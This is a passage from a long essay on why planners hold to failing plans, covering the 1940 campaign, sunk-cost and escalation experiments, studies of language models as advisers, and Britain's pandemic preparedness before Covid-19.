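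By then the Allies had few good options. Their best divisions were fighting in Belgium against a German attack strong enough to look like the main one, and could not easily break away. Allied bombers were attacking in northern Belgium, and the fighting there had reduced the British striking force in France from 135 serviceable bombers to 72 by 12 May. The Allies could still have switched their aircraft to the crowded Ardennes roads. Attacks there might have delayed the German columns, although German fighters and anti-aircraft guns would have inflicted heavy losses there too.

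### Where May and Frieser differ

May and Frieser both reject the idea that France was bound to lose, but they explain the German change of plan differently. May gives much of the credit to German army intelligence, and Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Strange Victory*, describes it as a major factor in moving the attack. Liss matters to this argument because he correctly predicted how the Allies would react. StrategyPage's *Book Review* points out that this fits poorly with May's advice to policymakers to discount area experts, since Liss was one.

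Frieser puts more weight on Manstein's idea and on the friends who brought it to Hitler. Hitler had noticed that Sedan was a good place to cross the Meuse, but Frieser argues that only Manstein was thinking of an advance all the way to the Channel. In a preface to Frieser's book, quoted in Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design*, Günter Roth says Hitler's intervention ensured the plan's adoption. These accounts are partly compatible. Liss's work may have shown that the idea was promising, but Halder resisted it for weeks afterward, so good intelligence was not enough to get the plan adopted.

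They also differ on the Allied failure. May stresses the clues that nobody assembled before the attack. Frieser's book, as summarized in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), treats both sides' campaign plans as sound and attributes the defeat to how the armies carried them out. Shuster disagrees and blames the Allied plan above all. The Dyle plan was a reasonable answer to the attack Germany intended until February, but it is hard to accept Frieser's view that the planning was sound in the case of the Breda extension.

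### Why only one side changed

Both sides had planned heavily, so the amount of planning cannot explain the difference. The Germans gave up their main line of attack after four months of work. Shuster suggests that Gamelin would have found it hard to rework his detailed timetables after so long, but Gamelin did rework them in March, to send the Seventh Army farther away. Leaving that army in reserve would have required less new planning than that change did.

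Luck played a large part. If the weather had been good in mid-January, the Germans would probably have attacked where Gamelin expected them, and historians might now praise him for ignoring Georges. The new German plan was also a gamble that most German generals opposed. A French army study of interwar training (Armée de Terre, 2019) criticizes the Dyle–Breda plan for leaving no significant reserve, but also stresses that the Germans took considerable risks in the Ardennes.

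The two sides were also judging different kinds of evidence. The Germans could test whether their own plan would achieve enough, but Gamelin had to guess the intentions of an enemy who could change his mind and did so in February. Both sides had the same extra months, but the Germans used part of that time to test a rival plan, while Gamelin extended the one he had. The British could have tested Gamelin's plan too, but according to Bernard Montgomery, then a divisional commander in France, their headquarters there held no exercises before the attack.

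Critics of the plans reached political leaders on both sides. Hitler was already unhappy with his plan when he met Manstein. Daladier, who received Taittinger's report, had given Gamelin a free hand and liked a plan that would keep the fighting off French soil. The British also agreed with the plan, so no dissatisfied superior or ally pressed Gamelin to reconsider it.

The Allies had no detailed plan for any other case. In the autumn of 1939 Gamelin had mentioned a possible German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but his staff never prepared a response to it. On the morning of 10 May 1940, Gamelin asked Georges whether he saw any alternative to advancing into Belgium, and Georges had none to offer.

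## Experiments on sunk costs and on making detailed plans

Experiments can separate two explanations for keeping to a plan that are hard to tell apart in the battles. People may persist because of what they have invested in the plan, or because working out the details makes them slower to notice that something else would work better. Nobody can observe what Montgomery would have decided in September 1944 with the same intelligence reports but no plan of his own to defend. Psychologists can make a similar comparison on a small scale, though most of the decisions are hypothetical. They give two groups the same bad news about a project, tell only one group that it has already spent money on it, and see which group is more likely to continue.

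### Executives and theatergoers

In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on escalation, with 240 business students. Each student played a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. To make the students who had chosen feel responsible, Staw had them write their names on every page of the case.

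Students who had picked a division and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave $8 million or $9 million to the division that had received the first grant. Staw thought the students who gave more were trying to justify their first choice. The first grant was $10 million in every group, so the experiment tests the effect of responsibility for a failure more than the effect of the amount spent.

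Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, randomly assigned 60 people buying season tickets at a university theater to pay the full $15 or to get $2 or $7 off. During the first half of the season, the full-price buyers went to 4.1 plays on average, and both discount groups averaged 3.3. In the second half, the difference mostly disappeared. The groups were small, but the participants were spending their own money and evenings, which is rare in this research.

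Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. A competitor then starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, and is faster and cheaper to run. Asked whether to spend the last million on finishing their own plane, 85 percent said yes. Other students heard about the same competitor but had no project under way, only an employee's suggestion to spend a last million on such a plane. Only 17 percent of them agreed. (The two cases are not quite identical, since a nearly finished plane is more certain to fly than a new idea.)

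Arkes and Blumer attributed the sunk cost effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. Their explanation and Staw's lead to different predictions about a new commander who inherits a failing plan. If people mainly want to justify their own choices, as Staw proposed, the new commander should find it easy to stop, but if they mainly dislike waste, the new commander should be about as reluctant to stop as the previous one.

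### Failed and partial replications

Staw's result has not held up very well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two later attempts to repeat it. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT records the other, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

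The broader finding, that past spending makes people more likely to continue, is much better supported. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found strong evidence for it in a review of more than 160 studies of escalation. The size of the effect varies a good deal between experiments, more than chance differences between participants would produce, and it tends to be larger when the imaginary project involves computers. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, uses 35 percentage points as the human benchmark, meaning that the share of people who continue is that much higher with a sunk cost than without one. The gap for the radar plane, the most popular textbook example, was unusually large at 68 points.

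### When persistence is reasonable

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a long essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that many apparent sunk-cost errors are not errors, and that some reflect a project's future value, which often correlates with past investment. Gwern describes a mouse experiment that separates the two. Researchers exposed mothers nursing either eight pups or four to a male intruder. Some of the mothers with four had nursed eight until a few hours earlier, so they had invested about twice as much as those who had nursed four all along. Both groups defended their litters equally hard, and mothers who still had eight defended theirs harder, so the strength of the defense depended on the current size of the litter and not on past effort.

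People may also persist in order to learn. Someone who is too optimistic about new projects and always switches to whatever looks best at the moment will never finish anything, so they will never find out how good their estimates were. Gwern notes that the sunk-cost effect often shrinks or disappears in experiments where people can repeat a decision and learn from it, as one would expect if people persist partly to learn. There is also little evidence that persisting because of sunk costs does individuals much harm; for the theatergoers who had paid more, it meant seeing an extra play.

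The expensive cases mostly involve large organizations. Britain and France went on developing Concorde, their supersonic airliner, although British officials privately thought it a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles made it nearly impossible for either government to pull out. In Gwern's account, the politicians and civil servants found at each stage that continuing was in their own interest, so the two countries could go on wasting money without any of these people being confused about sunk costs. Teaching them about the fallacy would not have helped much, and Nivelle did not need that lesson on 18 April 1917 either.

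Persistence can also help a leader's reputation. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and found that observers put more trust in decision-makers who escalated their commitment. Those decision-makers also behaved in a more trustworthy way. This supports Doody's view that people honor sunk costs partly so that others will want them as teammates. A general who stops after bad news may therefore lose some of his allies' confidence, even if he is right to stop.

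Gwern's objection is strongest against the habit of blaming every failed project on the sunk cost fallacy. It has less force against the experiments, since the students with the radar plane had nothing to learn by finishing it and no ally to satisfy. The objection is also less reassuring in war. Gwern observes that people commit the error more easily when others bear the losses, as soldiers do when their general persists.

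### Does a specific plan hide the alternatives?

None of these studies tests whether planning itself makes people slow to change course. The psychologist E. J. Masicampo, working with Roy Baumeister, tested this with an *if-then plan*, which ties a specific action to a specific cue and which psychologists call an implementation intention. In the experiment, which Scientific American describes, volunteers did a series of online tasks and had to remember to look up the actor Bill Murray's date of birth when they finished. Some made a specific plan to look it up on the movie website IMDb.

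When the session went as expected, the people with a specific plan were much more likely to remember. But Masicampo ended the test early for some people, with Wikipedia open on their screens. They could have found the date there with a few keystrokes, yet about two thirds of the planners missed the chance. People without the specific plan adapted and found it.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that a detailed plan can keep people from noticing an alternative. Sunk costs can hardly explain the result, because making the plan took only a moment. But the task was trivial, and nobody warned the planners that IMDb would be unavailable, whereas Haig and Montgomery had warnings that their plans might fail. The experiment is therefore closer to an army overlooking an undefended bridge than to one attacking uncut wire.

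The experiment also shows that the same plan can help in one situation and hurt in another, so the value of detail depends on how likely the expected situation is. Suppose that a detailed plan raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent if events go as expected, but lowers it from 50 to 30 percent if they do not. If q is the chance that events go as expected, the plan succeeds with probability

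0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

which is better than 0.5 whenever q is above one third. With these invented figures, planners should write the detailed plan even if they think it will probably not fit the crisis that arrives. They would do better still with a detailed plan and some way of noticing that it does not fit.

*Doubling-back aversion* (Dolan, 2025) reports a series of studies in which many people kept to a longer path toward a goal when backtracking would have saved them time and effort. Their reluctance came from how they thought about the effort behind them and the effort still to come, not from misjudging how long each path would take. A commander who has to pull troops back before he can send them somewhere useful faces the same kind of choice, and his superiors will also see him retreat.

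### Analysts and pilots

People sometimes seem attached to a plan when they are actually attached to a belief about the situation. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) tested this with U.S. Army intelligence analysts. Each analyst used maps and reports to judge where an enemy was most likely to attack, then received several updates containing evidence for and against that judgment. Their confidence was high at the start and tended to rise as the updates came in, whatever their initial judgment. They gave more weight to reports that agreed with their initial judgment than to those that did not.

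If people who disagree all become more confident as the same situation develops, some of them must be reading the evidence badly. These analysts had invested no money, lives or months of staff work, and had only a recently formed opinion. Gamelin made the same mistake about Belgium in 1940, and he might well have made it even without a timetable to protect.

People who have made a losing choice seem to go wrong more in how they judge information than in what they look for. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) repeated and extended a widely cited study which had found that such people look for information that justifies their choice. In three experiments, they found no such bias in the search, but they did find one in how favorably people judged the information once they had it. That fits Market Garden, where Montgomery's intelligence staff received repeated reports about the panzer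 divisions but kept finding reasons to think the divisions were finished.

Pilots are a good test because bad weather regularly forces them to choose between a flight plan and new evidence. Accident investigators have long worried about private pilots who carry on into cloud although they are qualified to fly only in clear weather. A common explanation is that they do not want to turn back after coming so far. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) put pilots on a simulated cross-country flight and made the weather worsen either early or late. If sunk costs were responsible, the pilots who met bad weather late should have flown on into it for longer.

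Instead, pilots who met the bad weather early flew farther into it before diverting, and gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Pilots with more flying experience turned away sooner. The researchers concluded that the main problem was misjudging the weather. A simulator leaves out much of what pushes real pilots on, such as passengers who expect to get home, so the experiment does not show that sunk costs never matter in the air. But it does give a reason not to assume that sunk costs are the cause whenever someone carries on too long, and it suggests that better information and more practice at recognizing trouble would help.

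### Confidence on the eve of war

The political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney think the important moment comes when leaders stop choosing and start carrying out their choice. "Crossing the Rubicon" (*International Security*, 2011) borrows from psychology a distinction between two mind-sets. Before a decision, people are in a deliberative mind-set and weigh the costs and benefits of different options fairly evenly. Once they have decided, they switch to an implemental mind-set, in which they concentrate on the task, ignore information that casts doubt on it and overestimate both their skill and their control over events.

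Johnson and Tierney wanted to explain why leaders often grow more confident of victory as war approaches, although a war does not become easier to win as it gets closer. In 1914 Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia all chose ambitious offensives and failed to prepare for a long struggle. Johnson and Tierney argue that these countries' leaders had become overconfident because they believed war was near.

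Some of the timing in the military cases fits this pattern. On 14 September 1944, four days after Eisenhower approved Market, the 1st Airborne Division's intelligence summary became more optimistic, though little new evidence justified the change. Haig also expanded his objectives in the last weeks before the Somme. The German case in 1940 fits less well, since many generals still disliked the new plan after February, and a war game exposed a serious fault in it 16 days before the attack.

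Studying only wars also creates a selection problem. Leaders who become less confident during a crisis are more likely to back down, and then there is no war to study. A collection of wars will therefore include many leaders whose confidence rose, even if deciding on war has no effect on anyone's judgment. To rule this out, researchers would also need to track leaders' confidence in crises that ended peacefully.

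If Johnson and Tierney are right, governments should plan earlier and in more detail, because planners are more open-minded before war looms. Their example is OPLAN 1003-98, a 1999 American plan for invading Iraq with 400,000 troops. They suggest the Iraq War might have been less costly if the government had used it in 2003. They also recommend keeping skeptics involved after the decision and appointing a devil's advocate to argue against optimistic forecasts.

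But having an early plan did not help the United States in 2003, because its leaders set the plan aside. Moltke's deployment plan was ready well before August 1914, but it left Germany worse off because he had cancelled the alternative. Johnson and Tierney's advice and Masicampo's result are both consistent with preparing several options in detail while there is time to think, and choosing among them later.

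### If-then plans for quitting

If-then plans can also help people give up a failing strategy. *Implementation intentions and disengagement from a failing course of action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared two kinds of plan for responding to disappointing results. People with an action plan decided in advance to switch to another strategy, while people with a reflection plan decided to stop and think about whether the strategy was still suitable. When people had a bad experience and then failed, those with either plan were more likely to give up the failing strategy than those who simply aimed to choose well.

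The two kinds of plan had different effects when results were disappointing but had recently been improving. People with the reflection plan took the improvement into account, while people with the action plan tended to switch anyway. Neither kind is always better. In the worked example, a rule that any warning cancels the attack would have lowered the commander's expected value by about 12 units after the weaker warning, because cancelling was worth −10 and launching was still worth about 2. After the stronger warning, the same rule would have raised it by about 31.

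An automatic rule therefore suits cases where the signals are clear, or where a commander cannot trust himself or his staff to think clearly at the time. A reflection plan, which calls for a review, suits cases where the signals are mixed, provided the review is genuine. Nivelle's 48-hour limit was only a reflection plan.

These results make it hard to say that planning itself makes people rigid. Masicampo's volunteers missed an alternative because their plan named only one website. With a plan that specified the circumstances for changing course, Henderson's participants did so more readily. The cue people are told to watch for matters in both cases, and few of the orders for 1 July 1916 told anyone to watch for uncut wire.

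### Remedies and ways around them

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992, again with students who had chosen a product that was now doing badly. Three of the remedies reduced escalation:

- *Minimum targets.* Students set in advance the lowest result they would accept before changing their policy.
- *Process accountability.* Students expected others to judge how carefully they decided, whatever the outcome.
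- *Less threatening failure.* Students heard that a bad result would not reflect badly on them.

Telling people that others would judge them by their results tended to make escalation worse. Governments usually judge generals by their results, as the French government would have judged Nivelle after 48 hours.

The evidence on accountability is now in doubt because two later experiments found no effect of either kind. The first followed the original procedure as closely as possible, and the second used more participants and a stronger manipulation. Neither experiment tested minimum targets, which are closest to a stop rule. Targets make sense without experimental evidence, because a figure fixed beforehand is harder to reinterpret than a word like "breakthrough".

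Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested two popular remedies in a working organization because most earlier research on them had used students. Having different people make the first decision and the next one helped, but only under some conditions. Reducing the risk that the project would fail did not help. The first result is relevant to Compiègne and Market Garden, where in each case the man whose plan was in question had the most say in whether it went ahead.

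Banks have tried such remedies in lending. A loan officer who approved a loan may be slow to admit that the borrower is in trouble. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that responded to a high-risk rating by watching the loan more closely or giving it to a different officer. These measures limited further lending to bad borrowers, but they also made officers reluctant to give the high-risk rating, because it would bring extra supervision. Gwern treats this as a cautionary tale, though the measures still seem to have helped overall.

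The loan officers' evasion is a serious problem for any stop rule, because a stricter rule gives people more reason to avoid reporting that its condition has been met. Hunter-Weston was already telling everyone that the wire had gone. If Rawlinson had ordered every corps with uncut wire to stay in its trenches, Hunter-Weston would have had another reason to say this. A stop rule works better if the information that triggers it comes from someone who loses nothing by stopping.

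### What students can tell us about generals

The experiments were designed to exclude good reasons for continuing. The students with the radar plane had made no promise to France and had sent no orders to forward companies. The results are therefore easy to interpret as evidence that people make the sunk-cost error when nothing else is at stake, but they cannot show how often generals make it when a switching cost or an obligation to an ally could justify the same decision.

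Haig was 55 in July 1916 and Montgomery was 56 in September 1944. Older adults are less prone to the sunk-cost effect than younger ones, and the experienced pilots in the simulator turned away from bad weather sooner. These findings suggest that experiments on students may overstate the problem. But experiments with managers and other business people also find escalation, so age and experience do not remove it. The army analysts were professionals too, and they still misread the updates.

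Students also decide alone and in private, on paper, whereas a general works through a staff that may soften bad news before it reaches him, as the Fourth Army's warning to critics encouraged officers to do. He may have reached high command partly because he presses on when others hesitate. He also knows that thousands of men may die whichever way he chooses. A classroom experiment cannot show whether that knowledge would make him more careful or make earlier losses much harder to write off than $10 million of imaginary research money.

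Experiments also can't show whether a particular commander is prone to the sunk-cost error. In a study of children that Gwern cites, answers to two sunk-cost questions correlated at only 0.17, so a child who made the error on one question was not much more likely to make it on the other. If adults are similar, the error depends heavily on the situation, and a general's having once held on too long is weak evidence of what he will do next time.

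### Language models as advisers

A military staff can now ask a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text, whether a plan still makes sense. The model has no career to protect, but many of the people who wrote its training text did. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini and varied the model's role over 6,500 trials.

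When the model played a lone executive, it did the reverse of what Staw's students had done. It gave a division it had chosen an average of $14.41 million of the $20 million if the division had then done well, but $4.65 million if it had done badly. A division that had done badly after a predecessor chose it received slightly more, $5.18 million. This looks like better judgment than the students showed in 1976, but the human participants in Białek's failed replication did roughly the same.

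In 500 trials, the model, acting as an adviser, never supported an executive who wanted to put more money into a failing division. It supported only 5.6 percent of plans to reinvest in a recovering division. It supported moving the money elsewhere 85.8 percent of the time when the division was recovering, but only 12.6 percent of the time when it was failing. The model would not be much help to a commander if it were likewise more likely to support abandoning a plan that was starting to work than one that was failing.

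Barkett and colleagues found far more escalation when two copies of the model discussed the decision. The escalation rate was 46 percent when one was in charge and the other advised, and 99 percent when they decided as equals. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also lists the same percentages as the average share of money given to one of the divisions. Those shares would imply an overall average of about 73 percent, but the paper reports 49 percent. If the escalation rates are correct, asking several copies of a model to agree on a plan is a poor substitute for an independent opinion.

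The last experiment told the model that it was an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues call this escalation, but the stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, based on future gains rather than past investment. The trial had no comparison group without the personal story, so it cannot separate the effect of this selfish reason from that of the sunk cost. It does show that a model will act out the interests of the role it is given, which matters when asking a model to answer as the general who wrote the plan.

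A model may also recognize a famous experiment and respond as it has read that people do. Bose checked for this by running classic experiments with and without naming them, using both the textbook wording and invented substitutes. The model gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in an unlabeled version of a well-known conformity experiment, but did so 83 percent of the time when the instructions named the experiment. The same model showed no sunk-cost effect under any of these conditions.

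These are single decisions about imaginary money, and the weaknesses look different when a model works through a long task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that AI agents could already do and changed something the agents' usual strategy relied on, such as a tool's location or behaviour. Each task could still be done another way. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy, which is close to what happened to the pilots. Training on changed tasks helped, and also improved performance on the original ones.

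Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to testing the effect of past work. They asked models to answer a question by searching a small set of invented documents, in which one trail led to the answer and another to a dead end. They first gave each model a record of ten earlier search steps, which either followed the dead end or covered irrelevant documents at the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to the useful trail after the dead-end record. The switching rate was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower for seven of them, and for the eighth, Qwen3-Next, it fell from 87 percent to 23.5 percent.

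Describing the work in the record as the model's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. Self-justification therefore cannot explain the result, and the models may simply have followed the direction the record suggested. This suggests that a staff using a model as an adviser can, as a precaution, ask the question again of a fresh copy that has the current evidence but not the history of the plan. The second answer would then be largely free of the influence of what has already been spent.

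## Britain's influenza plan and the arrival of Covid-19

Unlike the generals in the earlier cases, who chose when and where to attack, a government planning for a pandemic can choose neither the date nor the disease. Britain had spent years preparing for a new strain of influenza when Covid-19, a coronavirus disease, arrived in January 2020. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

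Britain's response to Covid-19 had elements of two failures. One is keeping a plan that suited the expected situation while ignoring evidence that the situation has changed. The other is planning for the wrong event, in which case dropping the plan promptly helps only if something better is available.

### The 2011 strategy

The government's only pandemic strategy was eight years old. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* used a worst case in which up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 2.5 percent of them would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. The department thought such high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together, and asked local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, possibly within 15 weeks.

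The most important assumption was that nobody could stop the virus. People usually fall ill two or three days after catching influenza, which leaves little time to trace the people they have met. In 2009 swine flu had spread widely before the international authorities knew about it. In models, cutting air travel to Britain by 90 percent delayed the peak by only one or two weeks, while a vaccine would take at least four to six months. The department therefore called any attempt to halt the spread a waste of public health resources.

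Most of the other policies followed from this. The government would keep the borders open, allow large gatherings and generally keep schools open once the virus was established. It would stockpile two antiviral drugs, which shorten influenza by up to a day and may prevent some deaths, but not masks for the public. In the first weeks, health workers would look for infected people and ask them to isolate. Once patients appeared with no link to a known case, health workers would shift to treating the sick.

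This was defensible for influenza, but Hallett points out that the strategy was of little use to a government that wanted to prevent most infections. It contained no system for mass testing or mass contact tracing, no serious discussion of long legal restrictions, and no plan for supporting the economy through them. It barely considered *mitigation*, which means slowing an epidemic so that hospitals can cope, and did not mention *suppression*, which means cutting infections far enough that most people avoid the disease, at least for a time.

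Officials nevertheless believed that a country ready for influenza was ready for anything. The strategy itself said only that the plans could be adapted for another disease, such as SARS "in health care settings". (SARS is a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2003.) Hallett leaves out "in health care settings" when she quotes the passage, which makes the claim sound broader than it was. The department seems to have been thinking of outbreaks in hospitals, not of a coronavirus pandemic.

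### Two exercises in 2016

British officials had considered a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19. In 2015 South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. By March 2016, MERS had killed at least 591 of its 1,652 known patients worldwide. Davies, England's chief medical officer, responded to the South Korean outbreak by ordering a one-day exercise (Davies, 2016).

Public Health England's *Exercise Alice Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus (MERS-CoV)* (2016) describes an imaginary outbreak that grew from three patients to 50, with 650 possible contacts. The participants debated whether to require people to isolate or only ask them to, but did not decide. They wanted to know more about the roughly 17,000 people South Korea had quarantined. They agreed on 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a live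 database of contacts.

In the published list of actions, the column for who would carry out each one is blank. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told the inquiry that officials had partly completed some of them. They never produced the South Korea paper or the quarantine plan. By September 2016 the department had suspended its study of quarantine in East Asia to prioritise other work.

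Britain had plans for coronaviruses, but on a very small scale. Public Health England (2017) drew up a response plan for individual MERS cases, and England's new treatment centers for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that a 2005 plan for a coronavirus outbreak recommended building up testing but was "lost" in Whitehall. The influenza planners expected millions of cases and did not try to stop them. The coronavirus planners tried to stop every case but expected a few hundred at most, so nobody had planned to stop a disease that might infect millions.

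Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. According to the UK Government's *Annex B*, the official report on the exercise, it began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. So nobody practiced the early weeks, when containing the virus might still have been possible.

Cygnus showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that officials should look beyond the existing strategy by considering asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, studying pandemics with different characteristics, and examining more radical ways of controlling transmission. Hallett found that the board responsible for the follow-up left all three out of its work plan.

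The board was due to finish in early 2018. It was already late when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and it did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped, and Dowden pointed to about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy. The extra staff were useful once the pandemic began, but they did not replace the missing plans for testing or quarantine.

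The strategy survived mainly because nobody with authority reexamined it. Officials noted in 2018 and again in 2019 that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, could not recall anyone advising him to update it. None of this looks like attachment to a costly plan.

### January to March 2020

Scientists learned early in 2020 that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than the official figures showed, and that it had spread abroad. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, argues that the government should have sped up its response then. It calls February 2020 "a lost month", and AI policy writers now use that month as a model.

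Officials were still drawing on the influenza exercises that month. *COVID*, a commentary on Britain's preparations, reports that their worst case had 80 percent of the population infected and half of those people showing symptoms. The resulting 40 percent with symptoms was close to the 50 percent in the influenza strategy. The figure was reasonable for an uncontrolled epidemic, but the assumption that nobody could control the epidemic was doubtful.

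Evidence against that assumption was coming from East Asia. China had confined people to their homes, a policy that George Osborne, a former chancellor, said nobody had thought possible. South Korea was already finding and isolating patients in January. Still, the evidence was weaker then than it looks now, because nobody knew how long these measures would work or whether the British public would accept them.

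The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says the government first tried to slow the spread. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and told households with a possible case to stay at home. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

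Britain had also stopped community testing just as the epidemic was starting to grow quickly, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. That decision fits the 2011 strategy, which called for a move from finding cases to treating them once the virus was spreading freely. But Britain had too few laboratories to continue testing anyway. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency had never planned to do mass testing. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said the agency had refused to use private laboratories.

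The shortage of tests also hid evidence that the policy was failing. Rawlinson's patrols on the Somme could inspect the German wire in a single night, but British officials had no comparable way to find out how far the virus had spread.

Reassurance from inside the government made this worse. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) describes the inquiry's finding that Hancock gave the prime minister's office a false impression of what his department could do, and that Wormald failed to correct it. Hancock had been similarly reassured. When he learned about Cygnus, he was told that a board was handling the follow-up, and he took this to mean that the problems were being dealt with.

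Ministers could have acted sooner. Modeling cited by the inquiry suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The effect is large because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many. The estimate is uncertain, since nobody can know exactly how people would have behaved, but the criticism depends little on hindsight, because a week earlier would have been 16 March, three days after the evidence became clear. Criticism of ministers' response in February relies more on hindsight, because so much about the disease was still unknown.

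The inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake, but accepts that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or unnecessary. In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government lists responding too slowly among the mistakes. A different party was in power by then and had little reason to defend its predecessors.

### Did the plan delay the response?

Hallett says that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when the pandemic arrived. Hancock told her he had dropped it because it was "woefully inadequate". On this account, the strategy could not have delayed the response for long, and the harm came from having nothing to replace it with. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that the government improvised the lockdown, with no guidelines for when to use one or what to expect from it.

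This is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own account of the first weeks. Slowing the spread differed somewhat from the 2011 policy, since the department had warned that local measures could not be relied on to buy time, but both policies accepted that most people would probably catch the virus eventually. Ministers seem to have dropped this assumption only in mid-March, some weeks after they began to depart from the strategy's details.

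The lack of a replacement plan cannot fully explain the delay either. Ministers went from issuing advice to imposing a lockdown in a week without a plan for one, so they could probably have done the same earlier in March. The influenza work even helped a little, because officials had already drafted emergency legislation. But Britain had to build a mass testing system almost from scratch, and recognizing the danger in early February would have gained only a few weeks.

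The influenza assumptions therefore probably contributed to the late lockdown, together with poor data and false reassurance. The missing testing system helps explain why Britain needed a lockdown at all. But this was some way from lock-in, since ministers changed course within ten days once the evidence was clear, and there is no sign that anyone defended the old policy because of the work behind it.

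Hancock thinks accepting the spread of the virus was a bigger error than planning for influenza. Trust the Evidence's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, a critical commentary, calls the focus on a single pathogen the main fault. Hancock has an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months. But his argument is better, because an influenza plan with mass testing and quarantine would have been useful against Covid-19, whereas a coronavirus plan that accepted the spread would have failed in much the same way as the actual plan. The two errors are connected, because the speed of influenza was a large part of the case for not trying to stop it.

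### What South Korea had prepared

South Korea also prepared for a particular disease. After MERS it added hospital beds and isolation rooms, and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived, the country identified and isolated patients early. Wormald told the inquiry that South Korea could contain a much larger outbreak of a dangerous disease than Britain could, and called this the key difference.

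Britain had planned for a pandemic. It had held large exercises and ranked highly on an international index of pandemic readiness in 2019. The comparison with South Korea suggests that what a country prepares for matters more than how much it plans. South Korea was partly lucky, since the next pandemic happened to be another coronavirus. Contact tracing might have helped it less against a fast-moving influenza, and Britain's antiviral drugs would have been more useful.

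South Korea had also lived through a MERS outbreak, whereas British officials had discussed a hypothetical one for a day. That experience may explain some of the difference, because it makes it easier to persuade a government to pay for spare hospital beds. In September 2020 Britain's health department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

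### More scenarios or more laboratories?

Several officials responsible for preparedness now think that Britain relied too much on plans. Wormald wants flexible capabilities that a government can combine to suit the disease. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, said that nobody can have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some capabilities are useful in most of them. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, similarly said that the staff available could not produce detailed economic plans for every contingency.

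Hallett agrees that no government can write a plan for every disease, but she wants ministers to study a wide range of scenarios and possible responses in advance. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the same lesson from the inquiry's second report, that leaders can react faster when they have considered more scenarios beforehand.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A government needs scenarios to decide which capabilities to buy, and even a rough study of a fast-spreading coronavirus would have shown that eight specialist beds were not enough. Capabilities also cost money before anyone knows whether they will be useful. Hallett puts the government's spending as a result of Covid-19 at more than £376 billion. If a standing testing system had a one in ten chance of being needed, and would then have saved a tenth of that sum, it would have been worth about £3.8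 billion, not counting any lives saved.

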